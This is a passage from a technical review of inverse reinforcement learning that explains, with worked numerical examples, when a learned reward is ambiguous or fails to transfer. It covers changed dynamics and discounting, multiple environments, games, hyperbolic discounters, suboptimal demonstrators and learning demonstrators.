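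Some sources are incomparable, meaning that each resolves an ambiguity the other leaves. For example, a noisy policy reveals the scale of the reward but never exposes redistribution, which noiseless comparisons of trajectories can expose even though they don't reveal scale. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. They add that most sources they studied seem to share similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment, so combining them there may help only modestly.

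### When the ambiguity does no harm

Uses of a reward also fit into this ordering, because the earlier test for harmless ambiguity is the same comparison with a use in place of the second source. The trajectories of an optimal policy are near the bottom of the order, so someone who only wants to compute such a policy can tolerate the ambiguity of almost any source, with the notable exception of noiseless comparisons.

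Demonstrations from an optimal agent are less useful to a learner that needs the whole policy ordering. Skalse and Abate prove that the optimal actions do not in general determine this ordering, except in an environment with one state and two actions. In larger environments, they determine it in special cases. If the demonstrator treats all actions as equally good in every state, all policies tie. If there is one state with three actions and exactly two are optimal, the third must be worse.

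The noisy models give a stronger guarantee. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model, and the observer uses the correct version of that model, the learned reward can differ from the true one only by shaping and redistribution. Neither changes how the reward ranks policies, as long as the transition dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is unproblematic under these conditions. In the three-state example, a program that plans with any of the three rewards that fit will choose $b$ and get the full 1.8 of true reward, even if it has learned that $y$ gives no reward.

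## Using a learned reward in a new environment, and learning from several

This guarantee for noisy demonstrators no longer holds when the transition dynamics or the discount factor change, but the observer often wants to use the reward in a new environment. Economists have the same aim when they use inferred preferences to predict the effects of untried taxes, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

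### A change in the transition dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee fails after any change in the dynamics, however small. Their theorem applies to every behavioural model whose output is unchanged by successor redistribution, including all three standard ones. If the old and new dynamics differ for even one action in one state, some rewards that produce the same behaviour in the old environment have different optimal policies in the new one.

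A stronger theorem uses the STARC distance, a measure of difference between rewards that bounds worst-case regret and runs from 0 to 1. For any policy the observer sees, the rewards that fit it can be up to the maximum distance of 1 apart in the new environment.

Suppose the commuter's lift works on 99% of mornings and breaks down on the other 1%. Her true reward for taking the lift is 0 in both cases, and the stairs are worth 0.5. An observer might learn a reward of −1 for a normal ride and 99 for a breakdown. The average is $0.99 \times (-1) + 0.01 \times 99 = 0$, so both rewards predict the same behaviour. Then the lift ages and breaks down on 2% of mornings. Its true value is still 0, but the learned average is now $0.98 \times (-1) + 0.02 \times 99 = 1$. The learned reward predicts that she will switch to the lift because it breaks down more often. A program that used this reward to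 plan for her would choose the lift, and she would get 0.5 less true reward each morning.

The rewards −1 and 99 could be replaced by $-k$ and $99k$ for any $k$. The average would still be 0 in the old environment, but it would be $k$ in the new one. With a very large $k$, this one action outweighs everything else in the reward, and reversing the sign of $k$ nearly reverses the ranking of policies. The same is true for a smaller change in the dynamics if $k$ is made larger to compensate. The general proof uses the same idea. The average rewards before and after the change give two equations in the rewards for the possible next states. Two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so the equations have a solution for any pair of averages.

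Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem with a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. An agent that tries to move right ends up to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these outcomes, while another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both rewards average 1 over the three outcomes. If moves to the left earn the same amounts with opposite signs, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. Once the floor is dry and every move goes straight, the agent moves right under the first reward and left under the second.

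These theorems describe the worst reward that fits, and an actual algorithm might never return a reward of 99 for a breakdown. A better tie-breaking rule can help, but if two rewards in a group are at distance 1, any reward it picks is at least 0.5 away from one of them. Skalse and Abate add that the problem doesn't require an unusual true reward, because every true reward produces the same behaviour as some reward that differs greatly from it after the change.

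A limit on the size of rewards reduces the error. If the commuter's rewards must lie between −10 and 10, then $k$ can be at most 10/99, and the learned value of the lift after the change is wrong by at most about 0.1. The observer has to know this limit from some other source.

### A change in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove the same two results for the discount factor. The results apply to every behavioural model that is unaffected by potential shaping, which again includes the standard three. The only exception is an environment in which all the actions in each state have the same effect on the next state. There the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor doesn't affect its behaviour.

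The three-state example shows that a small change in the discount factor is enough. From $s_0$, action $a$ leads directly to $x$, and action $b$ leads to $x$ through $y$. Suppose the potential is still 5 at $s_0$ but is −100 at $y$.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for $a$ | 1 | −4 |
| Reward for $b$ | 0 | −95 |
| Reward in $y$ | 2 | 102 |
| Value of $a$, any discount factor | 1 | −4 |
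| Value of $b$ when $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1.8 | −3.2 |
| Value of $b$ when $\gamma = 0.89$ | 1.78 | −4.22 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, both rewards favour $b$ by 0.8. At 0.89, the true reward still favours $b$, but the learned one favours $a$. The potential at $y$ makes the step into $y$ worse by 90 and the step out of it better by 100. These cancel at 0.9, but at 0.89 the later 100 is worth only 89. The error equals the change in the discount factor times the potential, so a change of 0.001 would cause the same error if the potential were −1,000.

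### What a second environment reveals

If the demonstrator keeps the same reward in a second environment, her behaviour there can rule out many of the rewards that fit the first. Suppose that in the second environment $b$ reaches $y$ only half the time and otherwise leads to $x$. The three rewards from the previous section all give $b$ a probability of 69% in the first environment, but they disagree about the second:

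| Reward for $a$ | Reward for $b$ | Reward in $y$ | Probability of $b$, first environment | Probability of $b$, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 69% | 48% |
| −4 | −7.7 | 5 | 69% | 19% |
| −1.171 | −0.371 | 0 | 69% | 69% |

Let $D$ be the reward in $y$ minus the reward in $x$. The value of $b$ minus that of $a$ is the difference between their immediate rewards plus $0.9D$ in the first environment, and the same difference plus $0.45D$ in the second. An agent with the true reward reveals gaps of 0.8 and −0.1. These differ by 0.9, which equals $0.45D$, so $D = 2$ and the immediate reward for $b$ is 1 less than that for $a$. So we can tell that the agent goes to $y$ for the reward there. The reward in the bottom row, which is the logarithm of the old policy, predicts the old behaviour no matter how unreliable $b$ becomes.

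The one remaining ambiguity is that the rewards for $a$ and $b$ could both rise by the same amount without changing the agent's behaviour, because the agent passes through $s_0$ exactly once whatever it does. A third environment, in which $b$ leads back to $s_0$, would remove this ambiguity, and the rewards would then be known up to a constant added to all of them.

In general, a wrong reward fits both environments only if its error amounts to potential shaping in each. For rewards that depend only on state and action, this requires two functions of the state, $w$ and $\tilde w$, such that for every state and action

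$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde\tau(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

where the tildes mark the second environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call two environments value-distinguishing if this equation forces at least one of the functions to be constant. Two maximum causal entropy agents with the same reward then reveal it up to an added constant. The observer must know both sets of dynamics, both discount factors and the weight $\alpha$ of the randomness bonus. There are $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ equations and only $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns, so with 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 equations for 20 unknowns. Cao and colleagues conclude that two environments are typically enough if the actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways.

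*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) considers two experts in different environments, then three environments, and then two experts who differ only in their discount factor. With two environments, one can check the condition by computing the rank of the system of equations. Constant functions always solve the system, so its rank is at most $2|\mathcal{S}|-1$, and if it reaches this rank, the reward is determined up to a constant. A third environment can help where no two are enough, because an error in the reward then goes undetected only if it has the form of potential shaping in all three.

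When only the discount factor differs, the equation takes a simpler form. Writing $u$ for $\gamma w - \tilde\gamma \tilde w$, it becomes

$$w(s) - \tilde w(s) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s')$$

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the right-hand side can't either. Two discount factors therefore determine the reward up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions of the state that have, in each state, the same expected next value under every action. According to Cao and colleagues, varying the discount factor is always enough in linear-quadratic problems, where the state changes linearly and costs are quadratic. With human demonstrators, this approach needs two people who want the same things but differ in patience, and the observer must know how patient each one is.

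### How different the environments should be

Two environments can meet the rank condition and still be too similar to give an accurate estimate of the reward. In the three-state example, an observer could find $D$ by comparing agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, whose value gaps are 0.8 and 0.78. Dividing the difference of 0.02 by 0.01 gives $D = 2$. But an error of 0.01 in one gap would change the answer by 1, half the true value, and measuring a gap with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 47,000 observed choices. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, the same error would change the answer by only 0.02. Cao and colleagues also warn that the system of equations must be well conditioned in practice, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies do not cause large errors in the reward.

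We can use the same geometry to tell when a reward learned in one environment will transfer to another. Changing the reward in some directions changes the demonstrator's policy, and these directions form the environment's identifiable subspace. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that a reward transfers only to dynamics whose identifiable subspace sufficiently overlaps with the original one.

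For example, suppose $b$ reaches $y$ 95% of the time in the new environment. The choice there depends on $0.855D$ plus the difference in immediate rewards, which is close to the combination that the first environment revealed. The shaped reward in the middle row of the table has $D = 5$ instead of 2, but it still favours $b$, with a gap of 0.575 instead of the true 0.71. The shaped reward with a potential of −100 at $y$ is far enough off to favour $a$.

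An optimal demonstrator doesn't reveal the size of the gaps between rewards in any one environment, but a series of well-chosen environments can reveal their relative sizes. Suppose the commuter's true rewards are 3 for the lift, 2 for the stairs and 0 for the ramp, and an experimenter offers her the stairs or a gamble between the lift and the ramp. If the gamble gives the lift half the time, she takes the stairs. If it gives the lift three-quarters of the time, she takes the gamble. Each new choice can halve the range of possible values for the stairs, so ten choices can narrow it to about a thousandth of the distance between the ramp and the lift. The experimenter never learns how large that distance is or where zero lies. Cao and colleagues report a 2017 result by Amin and colleagues with the same limits. If the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrator's behaviour in several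 suitably chosen environments identifies it up to scale and an added constant.

### Which rewards the observer allows

Skalse and Abate show that any change in the dynamics can make a learned reward fail, while Cao and colleagues find that data from two environments is usually enough to identify the reward almost completely. Both results are correct. They differ partly because they assume different amounts of data and partly because Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state.

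When the reward can depend on the next state, we can learn at most one average reward for each action from each environment. In the lift example, behaviour at a breakdown rate of 1% can't rule out the rewards −1 and 99. A second average, at a rate of 2%, would rule them out, because two equations determine two unknowns. An action with twenty possible next states would need at least twenty environments.

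If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, a normal ride and a breakdown must have the same reward, so redistribution is impossible. Skalse and Abate note that their two theorems about changed dynamics do not apply in this case. The observer can still account for a dislike of breakdowns by making "stuck in the lift" a separate state with its own reward.

This restriction alone does not make transfer from one environment safe. Skalse and Abate note that potential shaping survives in an averaged form:

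$$R_2(s,a) = R_1(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ordinary shaping stays harmless when only the dynamics change, but the averaged form keeps the old probabilities.

With a potential of −100 at $y$, the learned reward is −95 for $b$ and 102 at $y$. Suppose $b$ now reaches $y$ on only 99% of attempts and otherwise leads to $x$. The true value of $b$ falls from 1.8 to 1.782, still well above $a$'s value of 1. Its learned value falls to $-95 + 0.99 \times 0.9 \times 102 = -4.118$, just below $a$'s learned value of −4. Ordinary shaping would have given $b$ a reward of −5 instead of −95 when it led to $x$, and $b$ would have stayed ahead.

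Narrower classes of rewards can remove this ambiguity too. If the reward depends only on the state, one environment is enough for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, provided that only constant functions have the same expected next value under every action. The same condition applies to two discount factors. Skalse and Abate note that no two rewards differ by shaping if each rewards only a single transition. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that known features can also suffice if no combination of them amounts to shaping.

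These restrictions help only if the true reward belongs to the class and the algorithm returns a member of it. Skalse and Abate also consider classes that are likely, but not certain, to contain the true reward. For example, if the true reward has a 95% chance of being sparse and the algorithm looks for sparse rewards, a guarantee that holds among sparse rewards will hold with at least 95% probability.

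Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use two assumptions about simplicity to choose among possible rewards for maximum entropy agents that act for a fixed number of steps. Both the reward and the undetermined potentials can change from step to step.

The first assumption is that the reward changes rarely. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm starts at the last step and uses bisection to find the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain. It then repeats the search backwards from the start of that stretch. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The algorithm can handle each stretch separately because adding the same potential at every step absorbs any difference in the values at the end of the stretch.

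The second assumption is that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. The method puts the rewards for each step in the columns of a matrix and looks for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the policy. Minimising rank is hard in general, so the method uses convex approximations. In several grid environments, Shehab and colleagues found that the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. But an observer can't confirm from behaviour that a person's motives rarely change, because rewards that change at every step fit the behaviour equally well.

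If the reward function doesn't change during the task, a deadline can substitute for a second environment. At the last step the agent considers only immediate rewards, while one step earlier it also considers where each action leads. Comparing its policies at these two steps separates immediate rewards from later ones, much as comparing a patient agent with an impatient one does.

### Choosing environments to learn from

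Demonstrations are often harder to collect than changes to the environment are to make. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily vary the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the environment in which the expert acts next. In each round, the learner picks from a finite set of possible dynamics and sees a batch of trajectories. It aims to find a reward whose policy performs well even in the worst of these environments. They assume that the expert follows the maximum entropy model with known randomness, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action.

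The method measures information by how strongly a small change in the feature weights would change the expert's policy. It ignores directions that leave the policy unchanged. The learner first cycles through all the environments, because it needs a rough estimate of the reward to judge which ones are informative. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that would add the most information to what it already has. In the three-state example, thousands of demonstrations in the first environment would still leave $D$ unknown, so this rule would favour an environment where $b$ is less reliable.

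After $n$ rounds, the loss in the worst available environment is roughly proportional to $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. The first-phase length that is guaranteed to be enough grows with that number, although a much shorter phase was enough in the experiments. The rate also extends to dynamics outside the set, but with a bias that more demonstrations can't remove. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. Villin and colleagues also allow for an expert that deviates from the model, which adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is.

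### Rewards in games

Another agent's strategy can play the role of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. In one application, a ranger wants to anticipate poachers. The follower chooses with some randomness, but is more likely to pick actions with a higher average reward against the leader's strategy. Watching the follower respond to one fixed strategy therefore reveals only these averages, up to a constant.

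Suppose the ranger spends half her time patrolling the north and half patrolling the south. One poacher might get a reward of −1 for going north when the ranger is there and 3 when she isn't, while another might get 3 when she is there and −1 when she isn't. Both get 0 for staying home. Going north is worth 1 on average to either poacher, so with Boltzmann noise and $\beta = 1$, each goes north 73% of the time. If the ranger always patrols the north, the first poacher goes there 27% of the time and the second 95%. However much data the ranger has from the old patrol, she can't determine which response to expect.

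Bergerault and colleagues prove that some games have this problem for every fixed leader strategy. With data from only one strategy, no algorithm can guarantee, with a probability above one half, that the leader's loss falls below a certain positive level. They therefore vary the leader's strategy, choosing the strategies that reveal most about the follower's reward. For a reward with $d$ features, the loss after $K$ interactions is then at most about $d/\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that in some games no method can do better than a constant times $\sqrt{d/K}$, so the dependence on $K$ is nearly the best possible.

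This is slower than the single-agent rate of $1/n$. With a single agent, the learner maximises the reward it is estimating, so a small error of size $e$ causes a loss of only about $e^2$. The leader's objective differs from the follower's, so her loss can be proportional to the error in the estimate of the follower's reward.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

All these results assume that the observer knows what the agent believes about the effects of its actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the opposite case, in which the observer has data on the utility the agent earns but doesn't know its world model, meaning its beliefs about cause and effect. They assume that an AI system maximises expected utility according to this model and is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the results of its decisions in its training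 environment.

In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure whichever treatment they get. All of these patients do well with treatment 1, and half do well with treatment 0. The hospital then gives everyone a second drug that ensures good blood pressure, and the observer wants to know which treatment the system will choose.

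The data don't show what the system expects for the other 60% of patients once their blood pressure improves. Treatment 1 could succeed in 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that match all the original data. In one, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of patients and treatment 0 in 20%, while in the other the success rates are 40% and 80%. The observer therefore can't predict which treatment the system will choose, even though the system is competent and its goal is known.

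Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision after such an intervention. In this simple case, one treatment's lowest possible success rate must exceed the other's highest possible rate. This requirement is easier to meet when the original data already contain many examples of the new condition. If 90% of patients had good blood pressure from the start, only 10% of outcomes would be unknown. The observer could then rule out a treatment if its known successes, as a share of all patients, were more than 10 percentage points below the other's.

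## Demonstrators who are impatient, suboptimal or still learning

The three standard models assume that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, knows her environment, and makes either no mistakes or mistakes of one particular form. An observer who knows how a demonstrator departs from these assumptions can build the departure into the behavioural model. For example, an impatient person may prefer 10 euros today to 15 tomorrow, but 15 euros in eleven days to 10 in ten. No exponential discount factor fits both choices, because the first requires a factor below two-thirds and the second a factor above it. Hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides a reward by one plus its delay, fits both. With delays measured in days, 10 euros today are worth 10 and 15 tomorrow are worth 7.5, while 10 euros in ten days are worth 0.91 and 15 in eleven days are worth 1.25.

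Suppose the observer knows that the smaller reward is 10 and wants to infer the larger one. If she assumes exponential discounting at 0.9, she infers from the first choice that the larger reward is below 11.1 and from the second that it is above 11.1. If she knows the hyperbolic rule, she infers from the two choices that it is between 10.9 and 20, which includes the true value of 15. Knowing the bias keeps the true reward among the candidates, but the other candidates can still lead to bad decisions.

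### Three kinds of hyperbolic discounter

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lets the weight $d(t)$ of a reward after $t$ steps be any number between 0 and 1, with $d(0) = 1$. It focuses mainly on the hyperbolic case, $d(t) = 1/(1+kt)$, because many behavioural studies find that it describes people better than exponential discounting. Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless task, so most of the paper's results cover only tasks that end within a fixed number of steps.

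Exponential discounting is the only kind under which an agent never changes her mind merely because time has passed. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). If she buys it, she can exercise (−16) and enjoy the benefits one step later (30), or go home (0). With $k = 1$, her plans have these values:

| Plan | Value before buying | Value after buying |
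|---|---|---|
| Go home without buying | 0 | |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy the benefits | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

A resolute agent keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naïve agent takes the first step of the plan that looks best now, without foreseeing that she will revise it, so she buys the membership and then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would change her mind, so she never buys the membership. All three would be optimal under exponential discounting, but under hyperbolic discounting, an observer who knew every reward exactly would still have to decide which policy serves the agent best.

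Skalse and Abate turn each kind into a noisy behavioural model by putting a new Q-function into the Boltzmann formula. For the naïve agent it is

$$Q^{N}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \max_{\pi} V^{\pi,1}(s')\bigr)$$

where $V^{\pi,1}$ discounts as if one step had already passed. The sophisticated version replaces the maximum with the value of what the agent will in fact do later. It also needs a rule for ties. An agent may be indifferent between 1 now and 2 one step later, although one step earlier she preferred the 2, by 2/3 to 1/2. How she will break the tie therefore matters to her earlier self, and the model assumes that she chooses each option equally often. Skalse and Abate leave open which kind of agent describes people best.

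### Why the behaviour may not settle the best policy

As with exponential discounting, two rewards give the same noisy naïve policy exactly when, for some function $\Phi$ of the state,

$$Q^{N}_2(s,a) = Q^{N}_1(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Skalse and Abate call this naïve potential shaping, and they prove the matching result for sophisticated agents. They also show how to construct a reward for every choice of $\Phi$ by working backwards from the last step. The ambiguity is therefore as large as for an exponential discounter, with one free number per state in addition to successor redistribution. Unlike ordinary potential shaping, this kind has no simple formula and depends on the transition dynamics.

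In the gym example, we can add 20 to the reward for buying and subtract 40 from the reward for either action at the gym. The agent gives the next step half the weight of the present one, so the two changes cancel.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home from the gym | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Naïve agent's gain from buying | 1 | 1 |
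| Naïve agent's gain from exercising, once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Value of buying and exercising when $\gamma = 0.9$ | 8.9 | −7.1 |

Under both rewards, a naïve agent with $\beta = 1$ buys the membership 73% of the time and, if she has bought it, exercises 27% of the time. A program could plan for her with an exponential discount factor of 0.9 to give her future self more weight. It would have her buy the membership and exercise under the true reward, but go home under the learned reward, because the 40 subtracted one step later is discounted to 36 instead of 20.

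Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in almost any environment. The agent's action only has to affect the chance of reaching some non-terminal state at the next step. Then, whatever the true reward is, some other reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless the discount factor equals $d(1)$. For $k = 1$ the exception is a factor of 0.5, but even then the agent and the planner weight later rewards differently. A reward two steps away has a weight of 1/3 for the agent and 1/4 for the planner. A second theorem uses such differences at longer delays to construct environments where the ambiguity again does harm.

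A changed discount factor causes the same failure for exponential demonstrators, as the previous section showed, but in that case the observer can avoid it by planning with the demonstrator's own factor. With a hyperbolic discounter, however, any planner whose plans stay consistent over time must weigh some delay differently from the demonstrator. The ambiguity does no harm if the observer only wants to predict what the same naïve agent will do in the same environment.

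Skalse and Abate state the theorem about almost any environment for resolute agents too, but their construction fails if a resolute agent can meet the same choice at different times. At the start, she gives the next step half the weight of the present one. One step later, the two weights are 1/2 and 1/3, so the next step has two-thirds the weight of the present one, and adding 20 to the present reward no longer cancels out subtracting 40 from the next. Seeing how she chooses at both times can therefore rule out rewards that fit her choice at only one of them, much as seeing two agents with different discount factors does. The exact ambiguity for resolute agents is an open question.

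### Demonstrators with a known limit on their mistakes

An observer may know roughly how good a demonstrator is without knowing what kind of mistakes she makes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only that each demonstrator $k$ follows a policy $\pi_k$ that loses at most a known amount $\varepsilon_k$ compared with the best policy. A reward is compatible with the data if it satisfies

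$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) - J(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k$$

for every demonstrator. To give the limits a fixed scale, they require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions. Each condition is linear, so linear programming can search the compatible set. If the stated limits are correct, the true reward always stays in the set, and each new demonstrator can only make the set smaller.

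Suppose three drivers pass the same three junctions, and each takes the wrong turn at a different one. Every right turn is worth 1 and every wrong turn 0, so each driver loses 1, and the observer knows that no driver loses more than 1. The six rewards add up to 3, and there is no discounting. Reversing the rewards at the first junction is incompatible with that limit, because the second and third drivers would each have lost 2. But a different wrong reward is compatible with it. If only the first junction matters, and the wrong turn there is worth 1 more than the right one, the first driver loses nothing and the others lose 1 each.

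Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how much the truly optimal policy can lose under a compatible reward. The first is useful when some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and actions about as often as the optimal policy does, and the limits $\varepsilon_k$ on those demonstrators' losses are small. The second doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal. It requires that, under any reward for which the truly optimal policy loses more than $\delta$, some demonstrator $k$ falls short of that policy by at least $\varepsilon_k - \delta$. Kim and colleagues ensure this by comparing the reward with one that makes the policy optimal. The demonstrator's total loss then exceeds $\varepsilon_k$, so the reward is incompatible. An observer can't check this requirement directly, because it refers to the optimal policy that the observer is trying to find.

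A constant reward is again always compatible, because an upper limit on mistakes shows only that an action isn't too bad, not that any action is worse than another. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the compatible set, the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. Like Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rule, this choice relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

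They tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, using 100 trajectories from each demonstrator and the same limit of 0.1 for all. In one series, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The table gives the loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

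| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge, compatible-set method | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge, maximum entropy method | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, compatible-set method | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy method | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators in the second series ignore any given portal. A constant reward would have zero loss on this measure, so the low losses are informative only because the selection rule favours rewards that separate the demonstrators from the poor policy.

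A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and five demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% a constant reward would achieve.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are often unknown. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs. Limits that are too tight can exclude the true reward.

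### Demonstrators who are still learning

A commuter in a new building may try the lift, the stairs and the ramp for weeks before she knows which she prefers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who sees such a learner's actions but not her rewards, under two assumptions about how she learns.

The weaker assumption is that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average regret per step shrinks to zero. The observer can then do almost as well as she does by guessing that her latest action is the best one. If her total regret after $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's is at most $1 + f(T)$ in a problem with a single state. With several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the observer's regret by the number of states plus $f(T)$.

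The observer can't learn much more than the best action, though. A commuter who takes the lift from the first day has no regret whether she strongly prefers it to the stairs or is indifferent between them, so her choices don't show which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating the rewards, there is a no-regret learner for which the average error doesn't shrink, however long the observer watches.

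The stronger assumption is that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known $\beta$, using her current estimates of the rewards. It also requires the average error of these estimates to shrink to zero. The observer can then treat the overall frequencies of her actions as a Boltzmann policy and invert the formula. Suppose the stairs are truly worth 0.8 more than the lift and $\beta = 1$, but for the first 100 mornings the commuter thinks they are equally good. She takes the stairs on half of those mornings and on 69% of later ones. The observer infers a gap of about 0.71 after 1,000 mornings and about 0.79 after 10,000.

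If the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster. The bound is weaker when some action is very rare, because the logarithm of a small frequency is hard to estimate. It applies only once the learner has tried every action. The usual ambiguity also remains, so in a single-state problem the observer has to fix the sum of the rewards by convention. With several states, she learns the gaps between Q-values, so she cannot detect potential shaping, just as she could not if the demonstrator had finished learning.

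### What a learner believes

While the commuter is still learning, her actions reflect her beliefs about the rewards, which may be wrong. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover these beliefs instead of the true rewards. They study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. True payoffs are hard to infer because a good learner soon stops trying the worse options. Petriconi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Guo and colleagues that if the learner tries a worse option only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds, the error in any estimate of its payoff can shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. Going from a thousand rounds to a million reduces $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ by only about 30%.

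Their reference learner holds a belief about each machine $a$, with mean $\mu_a$ and uncertainty $\sigma_a$, and chooses it with probability

$$q_a = v\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

where $v$ is a known increasing function and $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This rule approximates Thompson sampling, a common method in which the learner chooses each machine as often as she believes it to be the best. The observer must know the choice probabilities, the learner's initial uncertainty and the noise in the payoffs. She can then calculate each $\sigma_a$ from the number of times the learner has tried each machine, and invert the formula to find the believed gaps exactly. The common level $\kappa$ remains unknown.

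Suppose there are two machines, $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and both the initial uncertainty and the payoff noise have variance 1. After eight plays of the first machine and three of the second, the uncertainties are 1/3 and 1/2. If the learner now chooses the first machine 70% of the time, she believes that it pays 0.44 more. An observer who estimated her probability as 69% would change the inferred gap by only 0.02, but estimating a true probability of 99% as 98% would change it by 0.23. Inference therefore works best while the learner is still exploring. Petriconi and colleagues apply it only to rounds in which she chooses an alternative to her most-played machine and both machines have choice probabilities above some cut-off.

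In practice the observer has to estimate the probabilities, which is easiest if the learner updates her beliefs only after each batch of plays. Larger batches give better estimates but slow the learner down. The theory also covers a learner who follows a somewhat different rule. If her choice probabilities are close to the reference learner's, the resulting error shrinks as she settles on one machine. A difference in how the two learners form their beliefs can add a permanent error.

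Petriconi and colleagues tested such mismatches in simulations with up to eight machines, 2,000 rounds and a cut-off of 0.4, giving the observer the exact choice probabilities. They applied the inverse of one reference rule to learners that used Thompson sampling, Maillard sampling or Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration. With two and four machines, the errors were smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling. Using the wrong function $v$ also caused a limited error. The analysis excluded the worst mismatches by keeping only runs in which the choice probabilities differed from the reference by less than 0.2. With eight machines, the average error over all rounds was very small, but mainly because few rounds met the cut-off and the others counted as having no error.

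In another test with four machines, the observer's assumed value for the learner's initial variance on one machine ranged from a quarter to four times the true value. The errors were largest at the start, especially when that machine was the best one, and generally declined with more plays. If the true variance is 1 and the observer assumes 4, she overestimates the learner's standard deviation by a factor of two before the machine is played, but by only about 2% after twenty plays.

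## Which wrong models of behaviour still give the right reward

An observer often doesn't know how a demonstrator departs from the standard models, so she uses a model that is wrong in some unknown way. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies exactly which errors still give her a reward equivalent to the true one. They extended the theory in 2024. Like most of the theorems on ambiguity, the theory assumes a finite environment, unlimited data and an agent who can reach every state.

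### Four conditions for a harmless error

As before, $f$ is the observer's behavioural model and $g$ is the process that in fact produces the behaviour. Write $R_1 \equiv R_2$ when two rewards agree by the chosen standard, either the same optimal policies or the same policy ordering. In symbols, the earlier definition of robustness has four conditions:

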